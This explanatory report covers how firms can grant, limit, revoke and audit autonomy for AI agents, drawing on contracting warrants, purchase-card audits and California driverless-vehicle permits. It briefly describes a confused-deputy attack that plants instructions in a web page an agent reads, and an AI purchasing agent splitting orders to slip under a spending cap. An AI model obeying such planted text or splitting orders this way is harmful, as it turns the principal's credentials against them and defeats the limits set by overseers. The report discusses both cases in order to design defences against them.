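# Choosing the unit of delegation when granting AI systems autonomy

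## What a grant of autonomy is and what it can attach to

A grant of autonomy is a recorded permission for an AI system to act without asking each time, within stated limits. Most of these systems are AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out steps on someone's behalf, using tools to do things such as search a catalogue, send an email or pay an invoice. The person or organisation that gives the grant and answers for it is the principal. The person, company or AI agent that receives it is the holder.

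The unit of delegation is what a permission attaches to. A firm can give permission to a particular agent, much as it gives a manager signing authority. It can also give permission for a single piece of work, for a kind of act regardless of who performs it, or for a result with the means left open. The choice matters most when something goes wrong, because it affects how quickly the firm can withdraw the permission without stopping work that was going well, and whether someone reading the records later can tell if the permission covered a given act. Older institutions have long made similar choices. Regulators permit driverless vehicles to run on certain roads in certain weather, armies write rules of engagement for kinds of act, and companies decide who may sign for what.

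A hypothetical mid-sized firm runs an AI purchasing assistant that can search suppliers' catalogues, place orders and pay with a company card.

### Ability, authority and approval

The assistant's card lets it pay any invoice, but that doesn't mean it is authorised to pay every one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the tools an agent can call from the uses of them that someone has authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that an agent may hold a valid token, the digital pass that a service accepts, and still lack authority for the request it is making. Attackers exploit this gap by tricking a program with valid credentials into using them for the attackers' ends, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the program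 will read. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

An agent can be competent to do something without having the authority to do it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of a legal assistant that may draft a correct clause but have no authority to send it. The paper describes an action by its operation, object, content, acting role, tool and time, so the same text can be permissible as a draft and forbidden as a sent message. An instruction to "notify the customer" doesn't specify whether the agent should draft, send, log or ask for approval.

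An approval covers one act that a person has looked at, while a standing permission covers acts that nobody has seen yet. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical specification for purchases by AI agents, provides for both. In its direct mode, the user sees the finished checkout and signs it. In its autonomous mode, the user signs a set of constraints in advance, and the agent later signs the checkout with its own key. The merchant must then test the checkout against each constraint. The merchant receives a signed authorisation for a specific purchase in both modes, but in the autonomous mode no human has seen that purchase, so whether it matches what the user wanted depends heavily on how well they wrote the constraints.

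### The fields of a grant

A grant that someone can later withdraw or check needs at least six entries.

| Field | What it records | Entry for the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may act | The assistant, under its own account |
| Acts | Which acts it may perform | Ordering and paying for office supplies |
| Operating conditions | The circumstances in which the grant holds | Approved suppliers only, at current catalogue prices |
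| Limit | Up to what amount | One cap per order, another for the month |
| Expiry | Until when | The end of the quarter |
| Principal | Who answers | The head of procurement |

Several of these have counterparts in the AP2 specification's *Payment Mandate*, which lists allowed payees, a range for the amount, a total budget, a range of execution dates and conditions for reuse. The amount and the budget need separate entries because a hundred small orders can each stay within the allowed amount and together exceed the budget. Software enforces such totals poorly. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name bounds on cumulative action as one of the two main unresolved gaps in the field.

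Armesto and Kolb work through an example in which an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting has moved. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the extra fare is below a cap. It must escalate if the trip is international, raises a visa risk or costs more. Within the limits it may place a hold on a fare and draft a notification. Armesto and Kolb call the permitted region a delegation envelope and define it as the set of actions that pass four tests together:

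D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

Here A is the set of actions open to the agent. The test σ holds if the action fits the request, ε if it rests on admissible evidence (say, seat availability less than fifteen minutes old), π if it follows the permitted procedure, and ι if the institution has authorized it. Because an agent often has to judge these things from ordinary language, there is also a probabilistic version, in which the agent may act only if the probability that all four tests hold reaches a threshold. The threshold never falls as the action becomes more severe.

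Passing the tests for each act separately is not enough, because a combination of permitted acts may itself be forbidden. A firm may let someone draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both in the same workflow. The framework is conceptual and is not based on a deployed system, so it is more useful as a checklist for drafting such grants than as evidence that they work.

Some grants leave most of the fields blank. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, where an agent speaks for a person without constraint, from scoped delegation, which covers part of that person's authority, and conditional delegation, which applies only in stated circumstances. It also allows a limit on how far agents may pass authority on to other agents (sub-delegation). A firm whose assistant can call other agents should add a field for sub-delegation.

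### The four units

Most grants fill in several fields, but one of them usually carries the others, in the sense that the permission ends when it does. In the purchasing case the four possibilities look like this:

- **Agent:** The assistant may buy on the firm's behalf, as a member of the procurement staff would.
- **Task:** The assistant may buy the furniture for the new branch office, and its permission ends when the furniture has arrived.
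- **Action class:** Any order for office supplies below a set sum may go to an approved supplier without sign-off, whoever places it and for whatever purpose.
- **Outcome:** The assistant is to keep the warehouse stocked with packing material within its budget, and may choose the suppliers, quantities and timing itself.

If the firm replaces the assistant with another product, a grant to the agent lapses, but a grant for an action class carries over to the new product. The furniture grant expires on its own, while the warehouse grant has no natural end and gives very little indication of which acts to expect.

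A limit can also fail because it applies to the wrong unit. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with authority to buy one item. It hands the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. The limit was meant for the whole task, but the software checked it separately for each agent. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent must reserve the item before buying it, with the check and the reservation done in a single step.

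With outcomes, the trouble starts earlier, because the permissions an agent needs depend on the plan it picks. An agent that has to prepare a report can process the records locally or disclose them to another party by sending them to an outside service. Security engineers follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a holder only the permissions its present work needs, but this rule is hard to apply before the agent has a plan. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put this problem to industry as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also asked whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task, which is close to asking whether the agent or the task is the better unit.

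Surapani and colleagues take the single tool call as their unit of analysis, a smaller unit than any of the four. They argue that software should decide on authority at each call instead of trusting a broad credential from the start. This is a sound rule for enforcement, but the software has to check each call against some grant, and a person still has to decide what that grant attaches to.

### Granting by one unit, revoking and auditing by another

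The unit a principal grants autonomy to can differ from the unit it can revoke and the unit an auditor can examine. Suppose the purchasing firm permits a class of small orders, but its IT staff can only disable the assistant's account. The firm has granted autonomy to a class of actions but can revoke it only for the whole agent. Its finance department records each order separately, so an auditor would examine individual orders.

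Mismatches like this often arise when a system translates a user's permission into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records that correctly but then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service can validate the credential and still deliver a message to someone else. Withdrawing the credential would stop all of the agent's mail, and a log of only credential checks would look the same for the permitted message and the forbidden one.

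Finer controls exist. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that can revoke a single link in a network of delegations and let a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent line of authority reaches it. AP2 deliberately uses different units for permission and evidence. Its autonomous mode relies on general constraints, while its evidence for disputes is a signed authorisation and receipt for each purchase.

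### Why a level of autonomy is not enough

Much of the discussion about AI agents concerns how much autonomy they should have, which is a different matter from what the permission attaches to. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design decision separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and an agent that can only do sums has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. They name five levels by the role left to the user:

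1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and carry out parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and feedback.
4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only for obstacles it cannot resolve, missing credentials or sign-off on consequential actions.
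5. **Observer.** The user can watch the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it.

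A certificate would help a buyer who wants to know how often an agent will stop and ask. It would help less when the purchasing assistant starts sending duplicate orders to one supplier. Staff would not know from its level 4 rating whether they can block orders to that supplier, cancel one job or only shut the assistant down, because level 4 is compatible with all four units. At level 5 the design does determine the unit, since the off-switch stops everything the agent is doing. The certificate also applies to an agent in a particular configuration, so adding a tool could put the whole certificate in doubt, even for work that doesn't use the tool.

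### Features of the task

How much autonomy to grant, and in what form, depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven features of a task that affect delegation: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much sensitive background the work requires) and subjectivity. Reversibility and verifiability matter most in the paper's framework.

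Reversibility is the degree to which a task's effects can be undone. Under this proposal, agents would hold standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are highly reversible. For high-stakes work, permissions would begin when the task needs them and end with it, with human approval where appropriate. If reversible work fails, the system may automatically hand it to another agent, but a failure in critical, irreversible work should lead to immediate termination or a call to a human.

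Verifiability is how easily a result can be checked. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegator hand over work only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keep dividing the work until each part is small enough to check. Code with a test suite is easy to verify, while open-ended research is harder and calls for a more trusted holder or expensive oversight.

Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but report no trial of it. The framework treats reversibility as a property of tasks, although their own examples suggest that it is often a property of individual acts. They count drafting an email as reversible and sending one outside the organisation as irreversible, yet a single task may well include both. A firm that rates whole tasks will tend either to delay the drafting or to allow the sending without a check. This is a reason to consider action classes even where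 the task looks like the natural unit.

### Measuring revocation and audit

Revocation means withdrawing a grant so that no further act can take effect under it. Three measures describe how well a firm can do this.

*Time to take effect* runs from the principal's decision to revoke to the last moment an act under the grant can have an effect. *Completeness* is the share of the routes to such an effect that the revocation closes. These routes include credentials sub-delegated to other agents, queued requests and copies of data. Zhou and Zhang explain why complete revocation is hard to achieve: cutting off a data source leaves earlier copies in place, cancelling an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted, and no revocation recalls information a recipient already has.

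*Collateral stoppage* is the share of sound work that a revocation halts along with the faulty work:

collateral stoppage = sound work halted ÷ sound work under way

If the assistant has twenty orders open and one is faulty, suspending the assistant also halts the other nineteen, so collateral stoppage is 100 percent. Cancelling only the faulty order reduces it to zero, though the assistant may then make the same mistake again. A principal who doesn't mind what else stops can achieve speed and completeness much more easily. For example, Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel an agent's active tokens along the whole delegation chain when its reputation score suddenly drops. That should be fast and fairly complete, but it would also halt any sound work that depended on those tokens.

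Audit means checking records to see whether acts stayed within the grant and who answers for them. One measure is *attribution*, which is whether the record identifies the agent that acted, the principal behind it and any holders in between. The other is whether the record is enough to determine if the act was *permitted*, which requires the terms of the grant at that moment and the facts those terms depend on. A log can identify everyone involved and still lack this information. For example, it may show that the assistant placed an order on a Tuesday, but not the price cap in force that day or how much of the monthly budget earlier orders had used. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the version of the grant behind each operation. They also recommend keeping a record of any request whose outcome is still unknown after a timeout, since an order that appears to have failed may have gone through.

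## Authorising a named agent, as signing authority does

A grant to a named agent covers whatever that agent does within set limits, on any job, until someone withdraws it. Organisations have long given people this kind of permission. A company authorises certain employees to sign contracts on its behalf, usually up to a fixed sum. The US government does the same for its own purchasing and publishes the rules.

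### The contracting officer's warrant

Only contracting officers may sign contracts for the US government. Their authority comes from a certificate of appointment, which practitioners call a warrant. The rules for warrants are in Part 1 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the purchasing code for federal agencies. The FAR Council, which issues the code, rewrote it in 2025 and published the new Part 1 under the heading *FAR Overhaul*. Agencies apply the new text through formal deviations from the old one. Defence contracting officers have used it since February 1, 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation*. The law firm Wiley reported in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that the Council published proposed rules in June to make the rewrite permanent. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules* lists Part 1 among the parts these rules cover.

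An agency head or a designee appoints the officer in writing on a standard form. The certificate must state any limits on the officer's authority that the law does not already impose, and the appointing official keeps a copy. The officer also gets written instructions on the limits of their authority, and has wide latitude to use business judgment within them. *AGAR Advisory No. 100* (2012), guidance from the Department of Agriculture, adds that the certificate must name the employee, not a position, and hang where the public can see it. The authority therefore doesn't pass to the officer's successor, and a supplier can check the certificate before doing business.

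Signing authority can be limited by type of contract, amount and place. Under the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) rules that FindLaw reproduces, a Level I warrant covers listed kinds of contract up to the simplified acquisition threshold, the sum below which agencies may use lighter procedures, and only within a stated geographical area. For very small purchases, agencies can authorise ordinary employees to buy what they will use themselves. This authorisation must also be in writing, but it does not need the standard form.

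The FAR lets officials delegate any authority unless the text says otherwise, but only contracting officers may sign, and being one doesn't include the power to appoint another. Edwards and Hoffman (2003) made this point on a practitioners' forum, under an earlier wording, when someone asked whether an officer could have a colleague sign for them. The Department of Health and Human Services goes further in *Subpart 301.6*, which lets only the head of each contracting activity make appointments and bars that official from delegating the power.

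A contracting officer can name a representative to monitor a contract. The letter of designation must set out the extent of the representative's authority and the period it covers, forbid further delegation, and warn that the representative may be personally liable for unauthorised acts. The contractor receives a copy. The representative cannot change the price, quantity or delivery terms, and must keep a file of actions taken under the letter.

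An agency ends an appointment by letter, unless the certificate provides for automatic expiry. Common reasons are a transfer, a departure or poor performance. The agency cannot end an appointment retroactively, so contracts the officer has already signed remain valid.

A deal that a government employee makes without authority is what the FAR calls an unauthorised commitment, and it does not bind the government. A senior official may approve it afterwards, which is called ratification, but only if the government has received the goods or some other benefit, an authorised officer could properly have signed the contract, and the price is fair. Funds must have been available when the employee made the deal and must still be available. A contracting officer must also recommend payment, and a lawyer must agree. The older text, *Subpart 1.6*, let agencies skip the lawyer's agreement, but the rewritten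 text dropped that exception.

A principal can therefore validate an earlier act by ratifying it, but ending an agent's authority does not invalidate acts that were authorised at the time. A firm that grants authority to an AI agent would do well to adopt both rules. Suppliers can then trust orders that were valid when the agent placed them, and staff can keep a useful order that was outside the grant without pretending that the grant covered it.

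### Signing limits and separation of duties

Companies usually set out their limits in a schedule. For the purchasing firm it might look like this, with invented figures:

| Value of the commitment | Who may sign | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | The purchasing assistant or any buyer | Approved supplier |
| Up to $10,000 | Purchasing manager | Written request from the department that needs the goods |
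| Up to $100,000 | Head of procurement | Competing quotations |
| Above $100,000 | Finance director and chief executive together | Legal review |

Public bodies use similar tiers. *Appendix GG*, an Army table of delegations, requires some approvals to come from at least the chief of a contracting office for amounts up to $10,000, and from a more senior official for amounts up to $100,000. At the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), most holders of government purchase cards could spend up to $3,500 at a time in fiscal 2024, and a few could spend $5,000 or $10,000.

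Separation of duties limits how much of a transaction one person can complete, in addition to the schedule's limit on how much they can commit. Typically one employee requests the goods, another approves the purchase, a third confirms delivery and a fourth pays, so a false purchase needs at least two people to cooperate or to be careless at once. Agencies have trouble maintaining this separation. GAO's *VHA Purchase Cards* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office on veterans' hospitals, listed inadequate segregation of duties among its findings, and two decades later a fraud alert from the VA's inspector general was still urging staff to separate duties (VA OIG (2025)).

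A firm can separate duties between AI agents and still gain little protection. Suppose one agent buys and another approves, each with its own account. If both run on the same model, an invoice that misleads the first may well mislead the second. Separating duties between people works because they tend to have different interests and blind spots. A firm can recover some of that protection by assigning approval to a different model, a person, or a simple program that compares the order with the delivery note.

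### How buyers get round a limit

The easiest way to evade a signing limit is to split a purchase into parts that each fall below it. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), which the accounting firm Sikich carried out, gives an example. NARA's cardholders made 11,153 purchases worth about $5.1 million in fiscal 2024, and the auditors tested 49 that looked risky. One cardholder with a $5,000 limit had paid the same merchant $3,209.77 and then, one minute later, $2,584.94. Both payments were for a single truck shipment on one requisition, and they came to $5,794.71. The auditors counted this as one purchase, but the truck collected from two places in Los Angeles, so the cardholder may have thought of it as two. Because the auditors chose transactions that looked risky, their sample can't show how common split purchases are across the programme. The inspector general had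 recommended better checks for split purchases in 2019, but NARA had still not put them in place by August 2025.

Other audits found more split purchases. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a VA case in which a cardholder, under a $3,000 limit, bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and then 16 more from the same vendor 22 minutes later. The auditors found 37 splits in a sample of 130 purchases, but projected only about 100 unauthorised purchases, worth $240,000, among the 5,100 in the period. The much lower rate suggests that they had sampled suspicious purchases. Another item in the same publication reports that a different federal audit identified 226,000 potential splits, worth over $560 million, by matching transaction data, but nobody had confirmed the individual cases.

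Cardholders split purchases partly because small ones are less work. A buyer needs no competing bids for a purchase below the FAR's micro-purchase threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*, this threshold started at $2,500 and rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017. Raising a limit removes the reason to split many ordinary orders, but it also increases what a careless or dishonest buyer can spend unchecked.

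A purchase can also be outside a grant because a condition has lapsed. VA OIG's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* (2017) found no improper splitting while a regional hospital network bought restroom supplies under a contract. After the contract expired, cardholders kept buying from the same vendor in 18 split purchases worth about $73,000, which were unauthorised commitments. In the largest case, staff without contracting authority bought prosthetics above the micro-purchase limit, and their cards did not block the purchases. VA OIG's *Audit of VHA's Purchase Card Use To Procure Prosthetics* (2017) estimated that about 53,400 of 87,100 card purchases of prosthetics in fiscal 2015 were unauthorised commitments, costing some $520.7 million.

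An AI agent may split orders without intending to evade a rule. If it has to buy $1,800 worth of chairs and the software rejects orders above $1,000, two orders of $900 are an obvious next step. The grant should therefore define what counts as one purchase. Under the FAR, whether a contract exceeds a threshold depends on its final expected value, including every option to buy more. The purchasing firm could similarly count all orders for one request, or to one supplier within thirty days, as a single purchase, and have the software check the total before each order goes out.

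### Actual and apparent authority

Suppose a firm dismisses its purchasing manager on Monday, and on Tuesday the manager orders paper from a supplier who has taken such orders for years. In most common-law countries the supplier can probably hold the firm to the order.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. A person has actual authority if the principal has told them, in words or by conduct, that they may act. They have apparent authority if the principal has led an outsider to reasonably believe that they may act. If a firm dismisses a manager who buys from a supplier on its behalf, the manager's actual authority ends at once, but the apparent authority lasts until the supplier learns of the dismissal or has good reason to suspect it. Similarly, a private instruction not to spend over $5,000 will usually not defeat the claim of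 a supplier who didn't know of it, if managers in that position normally spend more. The firm bears the loss because it created the impression and could have corrected it with a letter.

The US government has mostly exempted itself from being bound by employees who only seem to have authority. Under the FAR's definition, an unauthorised commitment fails to bind the government because the employee lacked authority. The supplier bears the risk, so public certificates and copies of designation letters matter a great deal in federal contracting.

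An AI system is not a legal person, and how far courts will apply these doctrines to software is unsettled, but the practical difficulty is the same. A supplier that has filled the purchasing assistant's orders every week for a year has good reason to fill the next one. If the IT department disables the assistant's account, that stops new orders from the account, but not an order that someone places by email in the assistant's name, or a recurring delivery that the supplier ships from its own records. The firm therefore needs a list of everyone who has been relying on the agent, and someone responsible for telling them when its authority ends. It could also give suppliers a way to check an agent's authority before they accept an order. Booth and colleagues asked industry how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action, and such a check would be one answer.

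### Fixed identities and standing credentials

The closest technical equivalent of a warrant is a fixed identity with standing credentials. The agent gets an account name that stays the same from job to job, and keys or tokens that work until someone cancels them.

Unlike a warrant, which is useless to anyone except the person it names, many digital keys work for whoever has them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that static keys and bearer tokens (tokens that any holder can present) do not prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. It also criticises giving an agent a person's own login, which lets the agent do everything that person can and makes the records show the person doing it. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them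 to the user or system that operates it. Protocols that tie a token to its holder's key make it more like a warrant, because a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

The purchase-card audits suggest that, in ordinary use, people other than the holder may use a standing credential. NARA OIG found two purchases apparently made by someone other than the cardholder. In one case, a colleague had saved the card details in a personal account on a shopping site. In the other, a payment confirmation had gone to someone else. Management maintained that the cardholder had made the purchase, but the cardholder had left and nobody could prove it.

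Cardholders also accumulated permissions. NARA's cards work only at approved types of merchant, and a cardholder who wants to buy from another type must ask for an addition. In 19 of the 24 additions the auditors tested, the office in charge hadn't obtained enough information to judge whether the cardholder needed it. Additions stayed on the card until someone removed them, and NARA had no process for removing them. In seven further cases, NARA could not document when it had closed an account, because the bank's system doesn't record closure dates. Auditors need that date to tell whether a purchase came before or after revocation.

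### What counts as the same agent

Unlike a human signatory, who remains the same person from one year to the next, an AI agent can keep its account name while nearly everything else about it changes.

A model update is the most common case. An appointing official grants a warrant partly on evidence of the applicant's ability. The applicant's judgment doesn't usually change overnight, but a vendor can replace the model behind a purchasing assistant in an evening, and the new one may read an ambiguous instruction quite differently. Spruce Systems (2026), a company that makes digital-identity software, proposed in its comments to NIST that identity should belong to the environment in which an agent runs, together with its storage, network access and permissions. This keeps records continuous and provides a stable place to apply controls. But such an identity could survive a complete change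 of model, and if the permissions come with it, the new model receives authority that nobody decided to give it. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed have the opposite problem, since a change to any component could invalidate them.

A sensible compromise is to keep the account name for accountability and make the version a condition of the grant. The grant would list the model, instructions and tools that the principal approved. If any of these changed, the assistant could still search and draft, but could not commit money until someone had tested it and renewed the grant. How much the old version's track record should count towards renewal depends on the evidence.

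Copies raise a different problem, because most signing schedules implicitly rely on the fact that one person can sign only so many contracts in a day. All of NARA's cardholders together made 11,153 purchases in a year. A hundred copies of a purchasing assistant could make that many in a day without any copy exceeding its limit per order. As with Zhou and Zhang's two purchasing agents, the cap has to cover the whole group, and it helps to cap the number of orders as well.

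The firm should give each copy its own identifier and the whole group another, with a switch at both levels, because some faults affect one copy and others affect them all. Suppose fifty copies each have four orders open, and a fraudster has fed one of them a false supplier list. Disabling a shared account would halt 196 good orders along with the four bad ones. With separate identifiers, the firm can stop only the copy that received the list. But if an update has made the model overpay, all fifty copies have the fault, and the firm needs to stop them together. Purchase records should include both identifiers, because a search for splits that looks only for repeated purchases on one card will miss an order that two copies divided between two cards.

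A sub-agent is a new holder of authority, even when it runs on the same model. If the purchasing assistant starts a sub-agent and hands over its own credentials, the firm has in effect let a contracting officer lend out their warrant. The rules for a contracting officer's representative offer a better pattern. The sub-agent would get its own identifier, a stated job and an end date, and could not pass its authority on. It could collect quotations and check deliveries, but only the assistant could place an order. NIST's post mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, that would carry information about the original authorisation along a chain of calls and help ensure that authority shrinks at each step.

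### NIST's project on agent identity

Most of these questions are still open in official work. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. They list existing standards that might serve, including SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software, and SCIM, which automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. The project would begin with agents inside an organisation and leave out those from untrusted outside sources. Its results may therefore help the purchasing firm manage its own assistant sooner than they help a supplier judge another firm's.

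The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By mid-November 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) had released a summary of the responses and was still taking comments. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still listed a draft project description as a future step. Anyone writing a grant of authority now has to decide what counts as the same agent without an official definition.

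### When a named agent is a good unit

The main attraction of this unit is simplicity. Staff can look up one entry to find out who may act and who is accountable, and one switch stops everything the agent does under its own account. Suppliers know whom they are dealing with. The unit suits work that is too varied to list in advance, as long as the limits are low enough that the organisation can tolerate the harm from a day of mistakes.

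A person who is answerable can lose their job or have to pay. An AI agent cannot be held answerable in this way, so the grant must name a human who will be. That person also needs the power to switch the agent off, because naming them is of little use otherwise.

The drawbacks grow with the agent's range of work. An assistant that buys furniture in March and software licences in April will usually hold permissions for both all year, and broad role-based access tends to give a holder more permissions than its current work needs. Anyone who hijacks the assistant can use all of those permissions. Collateral stoppage is also high, because disabling the account halts every job that depends on it.

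Agencies reduce this problem by keeping the contract separate from the officer. When a contracting officer leaves, signed contracts continue and a colleague with a separate warrant can take over. A firm can do the same for an AI agent if it records open orders in its own system and has a second authorised holder, human or AI, ready to take them over. It can also divide the assistant into several agents with separate accounts, such as one for office supplies and another for software. Each division reduces the excess permissions and the work that a single revocation stops, but it adds an account that someone must review, update and eventually close.

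## Setting operating conditions, as driverless-vehicle permits do

The firm can also limit what a revocation stops without dividing the purchasing assistant into several agents. It can keep one agent, specify the circumstances in which that agent may act, and later withdraw permission for one of them without affecting the rest. Regulators of driverless cars have worked this method out in detail. A permit to run driverless taxis covers certain kinds of road, areas, speeds and hours, and a regulator can withdraw permission for freeways while still allowing city streets.

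Operating conditions narrow a grant of autonomy and are not a fifth unit of delegation. A firm can add them to a grant for an agent, a task, an action class or an outcome.

### Domains and safe states

A driverless vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its makers designed the driving system to work. The term comes from J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving published by SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. The conditions can include places, times of day, weather, and the kinds of road or traffic that must be present or absent. One car's domain might be the streets of a single city in any weather except thick fog, while another's might be a stretch of desert freeway by day.

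J3016 also ranks driving systems by level. A level 3 system drives within its domain but needs a person in the driver's seat who can take over on request. A level 4 system handles its own failures within the domain, and a level 5 system can drive anywhere a person could. A shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace and a taxi that crosses a city at night can both be level 4. The level alone therefore doesn't specify where a system is permitted to operate, and the same is true of the levels that Feng and colleagues proposed for AI agents.

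Fog may come down during a trip, or a sensor may fail. The car then has to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping in a traffic lane may be enough in an emergency, but leaving the lane first is usually better.

A domain therefore limits a system only if the system can detect that it is leaving the domain and can then reach a safe state. Vehicles on California's roads have failed at both.

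### California's 2026 rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The text of the rules, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires a manufacturer to identify the domain its vehicles are designed to operate in, and to certify that they are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it (§ 228.08). The manufacturer must also list common conditions that the vehicles cannot handle reliably, such as bad weather, and describe how they react outside the domain, for example by handing control to a remote driver or by moving clear of traffic and stopping. Local authorities must receive written notice of the domain, every public road the vehicles will use, and the days and hours of service.

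The department relies heavily on what manufacturers tell it. They must describe a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicles are safe enough for their intended use. They do not have to hand over all the evidence, which can be highly technical and very long, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department also dropped a plan to make operators of heavy trucks list every route, after commenters objected that they could not keep such lists up to date as they grew. Instead, the trucks must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless those roads lie on a direct route between places such as depots and fuelling stations. Even for vehicles, then, a complete description of the domain can be too much work to maintain, and a general rule has to replace it.

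Before applying, the manufacturer must test its vehicles on public roads throughout the intended domain. The required distance depends on the vehicle:

| Vehicle | Test miles before a first permit | Test miles before an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vehicle | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 with a driver and 500,000 without | 250,000 |

Fredly adds that makers of ordinary vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each phase, first with a safety driver and then without one. For a first permit, truck makers may drive up to four-fifths of their miles in other states. The rules do not specify how many miles must be driven on each kind of road or in each kind of weather. Even a clean record over such distances is weak evidence about rare accidents.

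Once the manufacturer has a permit, it needs new approval to change the conditions in any of these ways (§ 228.12):

- a different level of automation under J3016
- a new type of road or a new geographical area
- different days or hours of operation
- a new make or model of vehicle
- a maximum speed more than 15 mph above the approved one
- the removal of a restriction listed on the permit

The speed rule measures every increase from the approved permit, so a manufacturer can't raise the speed by 10 mph twice and call each increase minor, the way a cardholder splits a purchase to stay under a limit. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* describes a large amendment that the DMV approved in November 2025, under the earlier rules. The amendment let the driverless-taxi company expand into more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and add a new vehicle, the Ojai.

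The list omits software updates, although an update can change a car's behaviour more than a new body does. The rules even require manufacturers to update the software when safety requires it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo's software and vehicles change so often that its past miles are hard to interpret. A grant that names the approved model version, as the purchasing assistant's should, avoids this omission.

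A deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up, so the power to narrow it matters. Under § 228.22, the DMV can restrict the number of vehicles, area, road types, weather or hours of operation, or require a person in the vehicle, when the circumstances don't call for a full suspension. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if there is an imminent hazard. The manufacturer then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have the restriction lifted, the manufacturer must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

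Emergency officials can also narrow the domain temporarily by sending manufacturers a message that marks out an area. Within two minutes, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. This rule applies to level 4 and 5 vehicles under 10,001 pounds from July 1, 2026. Sierra Daily News reports that any vehicle already inside must leave, but the two-minute limit applies only to the manufacturer's instruction. The time to take effect, as defined earlier, runs until the last vehicle has left.

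The rules on crash data are less useful for checking whether a car stayed in its domain. Each vehicle needs a recorder that stores read-only sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. This requirement doesn't apply when a car drives through a closed lane without hitting anything. The required minimum also excludes what the car does after the impact, which was the part in dispute when Cruise lost its permits.

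### Cruise loses its driverless permits

On October 2, 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again. Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but in this case it put the pedestrian in more danger.

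The next day Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol and showed them footage that ended at the first stop. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), Cruise did not mention the second movement. The department learned of it from another agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13. It suspended Cruise's permits on October 24.

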